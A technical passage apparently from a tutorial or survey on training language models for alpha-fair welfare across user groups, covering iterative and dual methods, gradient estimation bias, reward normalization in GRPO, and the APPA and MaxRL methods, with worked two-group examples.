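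The usual fix in that field is fictitious play, which averages the policies themselves. The last column of the first table does this, giving the newest policy a share of 2/(k+2) after k completed rounds. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) reports that in games with a single objective, such shrinking shares guarantee convergence at a known rate, because the procedure is then a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. An alpha-fair problem has a single objective, so the developer can use these shares without knowing s. The drawback is that the result is a mixture of policies, so the developer has to either store every round's model and pick one at random for each prompt, or train another model to imitate the mixture.

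### Small steps with refreshed weights

Training to convergence with weights that are about to change wastes most of the computation. It is cheaper to update the policy slightly, recompute the weights and continue. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, develop a method of this kind for any smooth function of several expected rewards. They want a base model that does well on several rewards after users sample many responses and keep the best, which makes their expected rewards nonlinear in the policy. The update works equally well when only the welfare function is nonlinear. In the notation used here, it is

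$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\sum_g w_g(\pi_t)\,U_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The first penalty is the ordinary one. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, where the weights are still accurate, and λ is the step size. In practice the developer samples a batch of responses, scores each with every group's reward model, estimates the utilities, forms the weighted reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. The whole procedure costs about as much as one standard training run, plus the extra scoring. (The estimated utilities are noisy, and so are the weights.)

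The exact update turns out to be damped iteration in another form. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation of the fixed point, gives a policy whose log-odds are a weighted average of the current log-odds and those that full retraining would produce. The share of the second is

$$\eta=\frac{\beta\lambda}{1+\beta\lambda}.$$

A very large λ gives plain iteration, and a small λ gives heavily damped iteration. At β = 0.1, the local limit of η = 0.64 corresponds to a λ of about 18.

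Convergence from any starting policy needs a somewhat smaller step. Suppose that for some number L, the frozen-weight estimate of welfare after a step never exceeds the true value by more than L times the KL divergence between the new and old policies. If 1/λ is at least L, every step improves the objective, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\;\le\;(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

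In the example L is about 0.223, so any η up to 0.31 is safe from every starting point, and at that value each step removes at least 31% of the remaining divergence. Takakura and colleagues prove that their method converges at this kind of constant rate when the objective is concave in the policy. Their theorem and the inequality above both assume exact updates to probability distributions. A network that takes clipped gradient steps on a finite batch only approximates these updates, and it may have no parameters that represent the next policy exactly.

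L depends on α and the rewards but not on β, so lowering β slows safe progress. At β = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction per step falls to 4%. Lowering β also moves the solution further from the reference policy, but this effect is small in the example.

### A second player who chooses the weights

A third approach treats the weights as variables in their own right. For any positive u,

$$\log u=\min_{w>0}\,(wu-\log w-1).$$

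Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the minimum at w = 1/u, where the bracket equals 1 + log u − 1 = log u. Each w gives a straight line in u that touches the logarithm at u = 1/w and lies above it everywhere else, so the logarithm is the lower envelope of these lines. The slope of the line that touches at a group's current utility is that group's welfare weight, before multiplying by the population weight.

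Every additive alpha-fair objective has the same structure. Mathematicians call the part that depends only on w the concave conjugate, and with population weights included it is

$$c_g(w)=\min_{u>0}\Big(wu-\frac{\omega_g u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\Big)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\omega_g^{1/\alpha}\,w^{1-1/\alpha}$$

for positive α other than 1, and ω_g log(w/ω_g) + ω_g at α = 1. The training problem becomes

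$$\max_\pi\,\min_{w>0}\;\sum_g\big(w_g U_g(\pi)-c_g(w_g)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

This is a zero-sum game. One player picks the policy to maximize the expression, and the other picks the weights to minimize it. For fixed weights, the first player solves an ordinary utilitarian problem. For a fixed policy, the second player's best choice is w_g = ω_g U_g^−α. A saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, consists of the fixed point and its weights.

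*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) uses this construction to show that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can also optimize a convex or concave function of a policy's behaviour. In one version, the second player sets the weights from the average of all past policies, the first player solves the resulting problem, and the output is the average policy. Without a KL penalty, the first player in the two-group example keeps switching between p = 0 and p = 1, but the fraction of rounds with p = 1 approaches the correct answer, 7/12. The bound on the average policy's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many rounds.

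Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar game for language models with a KL penalty, where the objective depends on the distribution of final answers. When the second player's choice is fixed, the best policy is unique and has the usual exponential form. They also prove that an approximate equilibrium gives an approximately optimal policy. They trained three models of around three billion parameters to give consistent answers, which raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 3.2 to 9.2 percentage points. This result is only indirect evidence for the alpha-fair game, because the second player in the consistency problem cooperates with the policy instead of opposing it.

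Because the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the weights, the players can also move in the opposite order. Solving for the policy first leaves a function of the weights alone:

$$D(w)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g w_g r_g(x,y)\Big)-\sum_g c_g(w_g).$$

D is convex, so it has no false minima, and its derivatives have a simple meaning:

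$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_g}=U_g(\pi_w)-\Big(\frac{\omega_g}{w_g}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The second term is the utility at which w_g would be the right weight. If the group's utility is higher than that, its weight is too high and should fall. At the reference policy's weights of 0.833 and 1.429, the optimal policy is p = 0.671. It gives A a utility of 0.703, above the 0.6 that matches its weight, and B a utility of 0.299, below the 0.35 that matches its weight. Newton's method, which also uses the covariances of the group rewards, changes the weights to 0.784 and 1.501. The optimal policy for those weights is p = 0.551, already close to the solution.

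Evaluating D doesn't require training. Its first term is an average over the reference policy's responses, and the utilities are averages over the same responses, each reweighted by the exponential factor. A developer could therefore sample responses from the reference policy once, score them, minimize D over a few numbers and train a single model on the result. *Fenchel Tilting* (2026) applies this kind of dual optimization to generative models in general. A nonlinear utility requires the marginal reward at the unknown optimum, which the paper's method finds together with the ratios of new to old probabilities.

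The shortcut works only if the optimal policy is fairly close to the reference policy. The number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence between them, so a divergence of 10 would require tens of thousands of responses per prompt. When β is small, the final training run is also very sensitive to errors in the frozen weights. Taking small steps avoids both problems by sampling from the current policy and correcting the weights during training.

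*FairDICE* solves a game of this kind for multi-step tasks. Its regularizer compares how often each state and action occurs under the new policy and in the recorded data. To separate the welfare function from the expected returns, *FairDICE* introduces a variable k_i for each objective, constrains it to equal that objective's expected return, and attaches a multiplier μ_i to the constraint. At the optimum, μ_i is the derivative of welfare with respect to that return, so it equals the objective's welfare weight. The method adds only one number per objective to its single-objective counterpart.

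In a small grid world with three goals and 300 recorded random trajectories, maximizing the sum of returns gave a total of 0.086 and a score of 0.500 on Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all returns are equal. Maximizing Nash welfare gave a total of 0.082 and a score of 0.996. The total fell by only about 5%, but achieving near-equality could reduce it much more if the goals were arranged less favorably.

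For the max-min objective, the second player's weights must sum to one and the conjugate term disappears. Adding an entropy term for those weights produces the softmin objective.

### Xiong and Singh's projection method

Each procedure so far starts again when the developer changes α. Xiong and Singh designed projection optimization to avoid that. Their method works with the penalized utilities V_g, in which the KL term sits inside each group's utility, so its solution in the example is p = 0.540, not 0.557. (They write mainly of objectives such as helpfulness and safety, and treat one objective per group as a special case.)

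Instead of maximizing welfare directly, they choose a level c and define a target set containing every list of nonnegative utilities whose power mean is at least c:

$$\mathcal{W}_c=\{z\ge 0:\;M_\alpha(z)\ge c\}.$$

The method aims to bring the list V(π) as close as possible to this set. The idea comes from Blackwell's theory of approachability, which concerns games where a player receives several payoffs at once and tries to steer their average into a given region. For a fixed c, the method repeats the following steps.

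1. Find the point z of the target set nearest to the current utilities.
2. Take the direction from the current utilities to z as the list of group weights.
3. Find the policy that maximizes the penalized utilities with those weights, and average it with the earlier ones.

The target set is convex because the power mean is concave, so the nearest point is unique. The shortest path to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle, so the direction in step 2 is proportional to ω_g z_g^−α. These values are the usual welfare weights, evaluated at the target point instead of at the current utilities.

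The third step is linear in the utilities, so the weighted geometric mean of the groups' optimal policies solves it. If the developer already has those policies, this step needs no training. Xiong and Singh take this rule from a decoding method by Shi et al. (2024), which handled only fixed linear weights. With c = 0.5, the point nearest to the reference policy's utilities of 0.6 and 0.35 is about (0.630, 0.397), which gives normalized weights of 0.387 for A and 0.613 for B. Combining the two groups' policies with these weights produces p = 0.618, which is too high, and later rounds bring the average down to 0.564.

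That answer still isn't 0.540 because of the choice of c, which has a large effect in the example. Xiong and Singh note that minimizing the distance gives the welfare-optimal policy when c is the highest level any policy can reach. For other values of c, they describe the distance as an alternative measure of performance. They suggest that in practice people can supply c or developers can tune it.

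| Level c | Policy nearest to the target set |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | The reference policy, p = 0.5, already qualifies |
| 0.459 | p = 0.540 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.564 |
| 1 | p = 0.703 |
| Very large | p approaches 0.818, the utilitarian policy |

If the level c is too low, the distance to it reaches zero and the method stops changing the policy. A very high c makes the policy less fair, because the nearest point is so far away that the direction towards it is almost the same for both groups and α has almost no effect. A developer can avoid this by raising c gradually until the distance no longer reaches zero. This search takes little compute because each new c reuses the same group policies. At α = 0, any c above the best attainable sum leads to the same utilitarian policy, so the problem does not arise.

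The theoretical guarantee is sublinear regret, meaning that the total shortfall over all rounds grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Xiong and Singh prove it both for a fixed set of comparisons and for training that collects new ones along the way. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and linear in known features. The theoretical versions need training in each round but no separate reward model. The practical version requires a reward function for every objective, but no training beyond the individual policies. It also drops the linearity assumption, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the version people would be most likely to run.

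To run the combined policy, every group's model has to process every token. A system that generates text one token at a time also rescales the probabilities at each token, whereas the exact rule rescales them once over whole responses. Combining the models saves the most training when a developer wants to compare many values of α, since each value would otherwise need another training run. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe another way to avoid repeated training, which is to prepare a small portfolio of policies with a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of welfare functions.

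The framework also covers groups that agree on what the objectives are but weigh them differently. Each group then has its own target set. We can train the policy to reach the region where all the sets overlap, or to minimize a combined measure of its distances from them. If the importance of each objective is unknown, Xiong and Singh estimate it from how often people mention that objective in their feedback.

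### Checking a finished run

Whatever procedure produced a policy π, the fixed-point property gives a way to test it.

1. Estimate the group utilities under π and recompute the weights.
2. Freeze those weights and solve the ordinary KL-regularized problem, which gives a policy π̂.
3. Compare π̂ with π.

One test of a policy π is to freeze the group weights at the values given by π's utilities and solve again. If π is optimal, the new policy should match it. *FairDICE* proves that, in its own setting with regularization, solving again with the final multipliers frozen gives the same unique policy. Without regularization, the frozen problem can have ties, so a correct policy can fail the test.

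The best measure of disagreement is β KL(π‖π̂), the upper bound derived earlier for the shortfall. It equals the gain on the frozen objective from re-solving. Game theorists call the gain from a best response exploitability, and *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) uses it to measure convergence. β KL(π‖π̂) also equals the gap D(w) − J(π) at the recomputed weights, so someone who has minimized D can compute it without another training run.

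Suppose a run stops at p = 0.60. The recomputed weights are 0.758 and 1.563, and re-solving gives p̂ = 0.465. The bound on the shortfall is 0.0037, and the true shortfall is 0.0012. Near the solution, the re-solved policy overshoots by a factor of s, and the bound exceeds the true shortfall by a factor of about 1 + s. When β is small, a nearly perfect policy can therefore produce a very different p̂, so the distance between the two policies would be a misleading measure of the run. A damped step from 0.60 towards 0.465 with η = 1/(1 + s) = 0.32 gives 0.557.

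For a large model, re-solving takes a lot of compute, and imperfect training adds errors. At the optimum, the weighted reward minus β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a given prompt, which is the condition used to derive the fixed-point formula. The developer can therefore test a policy with less compute by sampling several responses per prompt and checking how much this difference varies. At p = 0.60 it is 0.976 for response 1 and 1.031 for response 2, so response 2 should get more probability. The test needs only reward scores and log-probabilities, but it is likely to miss a good response that the policy has almost stopped giving. Adding some samples from the reference policy reduces this risk.

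## Estimating the weighted gradient from samples

In the two-group example we can calculate each group's utility exactly, but a developer training a real model has to estimate it from a batch of scored responses. Each group's weight is its utility raised to the power −α, so any error in the estimated utility causes an error in the weight, and therefore in every policy update that uses it.

### The training loop

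Each small training step refreshes the weights, then follows the ordinary policy gradient of the weighted reward, treating the weights as constants. One step goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch of prompts, and responses to them from the current policy.
2. Score every response with every group's reward model.
3. Update the estimate Û_g of each group's utility from these raw scores.
4. Compute the weights ŵ_g = ω_g Û_g^−α. For the power mean, divide each Û_g by the power mean of the estimates first.
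5. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_g \hat w_g\big(r_g(x_i,y_i)-b_g\big)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i\mid x_i)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here n is the number of responses and b_g is a baseline, usually the group's average reward. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to.

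Every reward model scores every response, so it takes no more samples to estimate the utility of a group that makes up 1% of the population than of one that makes up 90%.

Small batches give poor estimates of the weights. In the two-group example with a uniform policy, α = 2 and no KL penalty, B's weight should be 2.94 times A's and training should favour response 2. If a batch of eight responses contains response 1 five times, B's estimated relative weight is 4.67. If it contains response 1 only three times, the estimate is 1.84, which is below the threshold of 2, so the batch pushes the policy towards response 1. More than a third of batches of eight push the policy in this wrong direction, compared with about 5% of batches of 64.

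### Unbiased utilities, biased weights

Averaging over many batches removes noise of this kind, but it leaves a systematic error. Write the estimate as Û = U(1 + ε), where the relative error ε averages zero and has variance s², the squared relative standard error. Expanding the power gives

$$\hat U^{-\alpha}=U^{-\alpha}\Big(1-\alpha\varepsilon+\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{2}\varepsilon^2-\dots\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat U^{-\alpha}]\approx U^{-\alpha}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{2}s^2\Big).$$

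The linear term averages out, but the squared term remains and makes the estimated weight too high on average. This happens because an underestimate of the utility raises the weight by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. At α = 2 with a standard error of 10%, the bias is 3 × 0.01, or 3%, and the weight fluctuates by about 20% from batch to batch.

Under the uniform policy, 25 responses give standard errors of 10% for A's utility and 8.6% for B's, so at α = 2 their weights are too high by 3% and 2.2%. The shared part of this bias is harmless because raising both weights by the same factor acts like a slightly smaller β. The ratio between the weights is off by only 0.8%. With 1,024 responses, A's bias falls to 0.07%, so an ordinary training batch is large enough to make the bias negligible for a handful of groups and a moderate α. The bias is much larger at large α because it is proportional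 to α(α + 1)/2. It also matters when each prompt has its own weight, because that weight then depends on only the 8 or 16 responses to that prompt.

*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* analyses an estimator of this type for any concave function of several expected returns. It concludes that getting within ε of the best objective value takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories (complete runs of the task). Its proof that the estimator is biased relies on the claim that the estimated weights are too low on average because the objective is concave. For alpha-fair objectives they are too high on average, because U^−α is convex. The experiments used the same number of trajectories to estimate the weights as to estimate the gradient. With one trajectory for each, training went badly on both a four-user wireless scheduler with α = 2 and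 a four-queue server with α = 1. With four for each, training on the scheduler began to converge.

Ganesh and Aggarwal improve the 1/ε⁴ sample requirement to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for a single reward. Halving the error then requires four times as many samples instead of sixteen. Much of the improvement comes from a sharper bound on the bias. If the welfare function's derivatives are only Lipschitz continuous, the bias can shrink as slowly as 1/√B for a batch of B trajectories. If the function is smoother, the bias shrinks as 1/B, as s² does in the expansion above. Alpha-fair functions are smooth enough for the 1/B rate as long as every utility stays above some positive floor.

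For less smooth functions, Ganesh and Aggarwal use a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator. It draws a random level Q, equal to q with probability 2^−q, and samples 2^Q trajectories. Its estimate is the derivative from one trajectory plus 2^Q times the difference between the derivative from all the trajectories and the derivative from the first half. The multiplier cancels the probability of drawing each level, so the estimate has the same expected value as one from the largest allowed batch. With a maximum batch of 1,024, the estimator has the bias of a 1,024-trajectory batch but uses only about 10 trajectories on average, though its estimates are much noisier.

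Both versions can fail when a group's estimated utility approaches zero. A group with a true utility of 0.1 may score zero on every response in a small batch, which makes its weight infinite. The convergence theorems also assume that moving the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the policy, which is doubtful for a large network.

### Using the same responses twice

The bias calculation above assumed that the weights and the gradient come from separate responses. If the loop uses one batch for both, their errors are correlated. With the group's expected reward as the baseline, this adds to group g's part of the gradient approximately

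$$-\frac{\alpha\,w_g}{n\,U_g}\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{Var}(r_g).$$

Reuse therefore pushes the policy towards responses that make each group's reward less variable, which is not part of the objective.

Suppose p is 0.9 in the example, α = 2 and each batch has eight responses. The correct gradient points towards response 2, which helps B. Estimating the weights from a separate batch makes the gradient 6% too large on average, while reusing the same batch makes it 25% too small. Response 2 is rare, so most of the evidence in its favour comes from batches in which it appears several times. If the weights are estimated from those same batches, B's estimated utility is high, so B's weight is low.

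Sampling a second batch for the weights fixes this but requires more responses. Leave-one-out estimation needs only the original batch. It computes the weights and baselines for response i from the other n − 1 responses, which makes them independent of response i. The weights are still biased upward, by about as much as with a separate batch.

### Running averages

A developer can also reduce noise by keeping a running average of each group's reward. After every batch, the new estimate is λ times the old one plus 1 − λ times the batch average. This multiplies the standard error by √((1−λ)/(1+λ)), but the estimate then mixes rewards from the current policy with rewards from past ones. If a group's utility changes at a steady rate, the running average lags λ/(1−λ) steps behind.

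The table assumes a 10% standard error per batch and a utility that rises by 1% of its current value per step.

| λ | Noise | Lag error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 4% | 5.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 19% | 19% |

Long averages work well late in training, when the utilities barely change. Early on, they leave too much weight on groups that have already improved, and the policy can overshoot before the weights adjust. The average should start from utilities measured under the reference policy, because starting it at zero would give every group an infinite weight. A running average also reduces the bias from reusing samples, since only a share 1 − λ of the estimate comes from the current batch.

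### Weights that normalization adds

Many training algorithms rescale rewards, which changes the balance between groups. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. (The "group" in GRPO is the batch of responses, not a group of people.) Subtracting the average only supplies a baseline, but dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the prompt's gradient by a new weight.

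If the developer normalizes each group's rewards separately and then combines them, group g's weight becomes w_g/σ_g, where σ_g is the standard deviation of its reward. In the example, A's rewards differ by 0.6 between the responses and B's by 0.3, but normalization makes these differences equal and opposite, which removes the effect of A's larger stake. With no KL penalty, training then stops only where the welfare weights are equal. For every α above zero, this happens at p = 0.222, which is the max-min policy.

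Normalizing the weighted reward instead preserves the balance between groups on each prompt but weakens the KL penalty. At the fixed point for α = 1 and β = 0.1, p = 0.557 and the weighted rewards of the two responses differ by 0.0228. Normalization increases that gap to about 2, far more than the penalty can offset, so the policy moves to p = 0.583, the optimum without a penalty. Normalization also gives extra weight to prompts where the weighted rewards are nearly tied, including those where the groups' interests almost cancel.

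For pass/fail rewards, the added weight has a simple formula. Let p now be the pass rate, the probability that a response to a given prompt is correct. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write the gradient as a factor times the difference between the average ∇log π over correct responses and the average over incorrect ones. With mean subtraction alone, the factor is the variance p(1−p). Also dividing by the standard deviation makes it √(p(1−p)).

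This factor is largest at p = 1/2, which makes GRPO look as if it concentrated on prompts of medium difficulty. But the difference that it multiplies also depends on p. Because ∇log π averages to zero over all responses, the difference equals ∇p/(p(1−p)), so GRPO's gradient is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula in this second form. Relative to training on the average pass rate, GRPO puts the least weight on prompts of medium difficulty and the most on those that the model almost always fails or passes. For hard prompts, the weight is close to p^(−1/2), the alpha-fair weight at α = 1/2. For easy prompts, the weight rises with the pass rate, which cannot happen under an inequality-averse welfare function.

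Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that normalizing within each batch favours dominant preferences. They train a model that is given each user's preference group, and normalize each reward by the running mean and standard deviation of that group's past rewards. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% at picking a user's next film from four candidates. The running mean is another baseline, so in expectation the method differs from GRPO only in the divisor. Dividing by each group's standard deviation puts the groups' rewards into comparable units but doesn't favour the worse-off. Two groups with average rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 and the same standard deviation would get equal weight.

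An alpha-fair training loop should therefore compute utilities and weights from raw scores. If the rewards need rescaling, dividing them by the same number for every group and prompt keeps the balance that α specifies.

### APPA

*APPA*, published in April 2026, describes a complete training loop with a running average. The method is federated, so each group keeps its preference data private. A central server sends the model's responses to each group, which scores them with its own preference predictor and returns only the scores. The groups are countries in one dataset of survey questions and US demographic groups in another. The model answers each question by predicting how a typical group would respond, and each group's reward measures how close the answer is to that group's predicted opinions.

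The server updates each group's history h_g with λ = 0.8 and computes weights for the next iteration,

$$a_g=\frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/T\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((1-h_k)/T\big)},\qquad T=0.1.$$

A group whose history is 0.1 lower than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight. Near h = 0.8, a 1% rise in a group's history cuts its weight relative to the others by about 8%, so the rule is locally as inequality-averse as an alpha-fair objective with α = 8. Softmin also produces weights of this exponential form. The histories can start at zero, because the formula then gives equal weights. Since the weights come from earlier batches, they add no reuse bias.

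The weights then enter the reward for a response as log((1/N) Σ exp(a_g r_g)), where N is the number of groups. The derivative with respect to r_g is proportional to a_g exp(a_g r_g), so a group's effective weight rises with its reward for that response. If two groups have equal histories and a response gives one a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.2, the group with the higher reward gets 1.42 times the weight. This effect is usually smaller than that of the gap between histories, and it almost vanishes with many groups, but it works against the purpose of the method. Using a plain sum of a_g r_g would avoid it.

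APPA switches to a plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.99. For each question, the index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean, and the server averages it over questions. An index of 0.99 corresponds to a c of about 10%. An earlier version, in Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a threshold of 0.9. On the country data, the untrained models in the later experiments already score about 0.94 when predicting opinion distributions, so the old threshold would have switched off the adaptive weights from the start. Because the index compares groups within each question, two groups that take turns being favoured would look unequal even if their averages were the same.

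The table gives the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-off group, for five of the twelve combinations of dataset, task and model.

| Task and model | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion distributions, countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Opinion distributions, countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
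| Ranking answers, countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking answers, US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Ranking answers, US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA's largest gain over mean aggregation for the worst-off group is 28%, in the third row. In the last row, minimum aggregation does slightly better than APPA for the worst-off group. Minimum aggregation also has a higher average score than APPA, 0.823 against 0.780, when Qwen3-0.6B predicts opinion distributions for US groups.

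These results are weaker evidence for adaptive weights than they seem. In Srewa and colleagues' formulas, the minimum baseline takes the lowest group score for each response, so it doesn't maximize the worst-off group's expected reward and isn't the max-min objective used here. APPA also usually has a higher average score than the baseline trained to maximize that average. A different trade-off between groups can't explain this, because no policy can have a higher average than the one that maximizes it. Training on the mean must have stopped short of its optimum or generalized less well to the test questions. The tables have no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

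### Prompts in the place of groups

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* applies the α = 1 objective with prompts as the groups and pass rates as the utilities. Its method, MaxRL, is designed to maximize the average of log p over prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. The name comes from maximum likelihood in statistics, the usual objective for training a classifier, which maximizes the log probability of the correct answer.

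For a prompt with N sampled responses, of which K are correct, ordinary training sums ∇log π over the correct responses and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K instead, and skips the prompt if K is zero. It uses the same responses for the weight and the gradient, but the two biases described earlier nearly cancel for pass/fail rewards at α = 1 without a baseline, though they would not at α = 2. At α = 1, plugging in the estimated pass rate makes the result too large by a fraction (1−p)/(Np), and reusing the responses makes it too small by the same amount.

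The exact answer takes one line. Whenever K is at least 1, the correct responses are a random sample of all correct responses, over which ∇log π averages to ∇p/p. This happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_N]=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

This is exactly the gradient of −Σ(1−p)^k/k for k from 1 to N, the first N terms of the series for log p. One response per prompt gives ordinary training on the pass rate, and more responses bring the objective closer to log p. Also subtracting the average of ∇log π to reduce noise gives the gradient of the first N − 1 terms instead. The weight is at most N, which avoids infinite weights but limits the priority of the hardest prompts.

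| Pass rate | GRPO | α = 1/2 | MaxRL, N = 16 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 10 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible, MaxRL nearly matched it with enough samples, while training on the expected reward barely improved on a random start. On mazes, MaxRL with 4 responses per prompt beat ordinary training with 128. In larger tests, which trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 competition, the larger model solved 27 after MaxRL and 23 after GRPO, the same number as before either kind of training.

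The comparison with a power objective comes closest to a test of α, because that objective maximizes the average of √p, which is the alpha-fair objective at α = 1/2. MaxRL did better on image classification, on the mazes and on grade-school mathematics, where its advantage was about 20% when the model had 2,048 attempts per problem. On the four larger benchmarks it matched or beat the power objective. These results favour α = 1 over α = 1/2, but the comparison did not test higher values. The two methods also shared a learning rate, although the power objective's weight, 1/(2√p), is never more than half of 1/p, the weight at α = 1. The power objective's smaller steps may therefore explain part of the gap, unless the optimizer compensated for them.

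MaxRL also raised the average pass rate above what training on that average achieved, much as APPA did with average scores. MaxRL's gain is easier to explain. The gradient ∇p equals p(1−p) times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses, so a prompt with a pass rate near zero contributes almost nothing to ordinary training. Dividing by p restores its contribution. In another maze experiment, MaxRL solved 92.2% of mazes within 16 attempts, compared with 76.7% for a method that optimizes exactly that measure. So inequality-averse weights can help a model learn even when equality between prompts doesn't matter in itself. This benefit differs from fairness between groups of people, where one group's gain may be another's permanent loss.

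The same division works for rewards that are not pass/fail, as long as they are nonnegative with a positive average. The developer subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by that average instead of by the standard deviation. This version also outperformed GRPO in a maze task with higher rewards for shorter paths. For groups of people at α = 1, the developer instead divides each group's rewards by that group's average reward over all prompts. The exact formula for the expected gradient no longer applies, but the remaining bias is small when each average is computed from hundreds of responses.

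## What goes wrong as alpha grows

The MaxRL results favour α = 1 over α = 1/2, but a developer who cares mainly about the worst-off group may want an α far above 1. Training then runs into three problems: gradients vanish, the group weights become noisy, and the objective curves so sharply that steps of ordinary size overshoot. Each can look like a plateau in the reward curve, but they need different fixes.

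### How large alpha must be

The earlier bound on the power mean also shows how fast the α-fair policy approaches max-min. With n equally weighted groups, the power mean lies between the smallest utility and n^(1/(α−1)) times that utility. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues prove a version of this bound in *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (2020), which studies how to divide indivisible goods. With ten people, their result implies that the power mean is within 7.2% of the smallest utility once α reaches about 34.

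Let π_α be the policy that maximizes the power mean and π_∞ the max-min policy. Then

$$n^{1/(\alpha-1)}\,\min_g U_g(\pi_\alpha)\;\ge\;M_\alpha(\pi_\alpha)\;\ge\;M_\alpha(\pi_\infty)\;\ge\;\min_g U_g(\pi_\infty).$$

The outer inequalities are the two bounds on the power mean, and the middle one holds because no policy has a higher power mean than π_α. The worst-off group under the α-fair policy therefore gets at least n^(−1/(α−1)) of the max-min value. To bring the two values within a factor of 1 + ε, it is enough that

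$$\alpha\;\ge\;1+\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

| Equal groups | α for a factor of 1.2 | α for a factor of 1.05 | α for a factor of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 48.2 | 232 |
| 100 | 26.3 | 95.4 | 464 |

When population weights differ, 1/ω replaces n, where ω is the weight of the group that ends up worst off. If that group has 1% of the population, α must be as large as it would be for 100 equal groups. The argument also holds with a KL penalty outside the power mean. With ten groups and α = 48.2, the policy's score on the penalized max-min objective falls short of the best possible by at most 5% of the worst-off group's utility.

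Marašević, Stein and Zussman (2015), in *A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems*, arrive at a similar number for a different problem, in which users share resources under linear capacity limits. They prove that every user's α-fair allocation, not just the smallest, is within a fraction ε of that user's max-min allocation once

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(R\,n\,A)}{\varepsilon}.$$

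R is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and A is the largest coefficient in the capacity limits, scaled so that every nonzero coefficient is at least 1. For ten equally weighted users with ε = 0.05, this gives α = 46 when A = 1 and α = 92 when A = 10.

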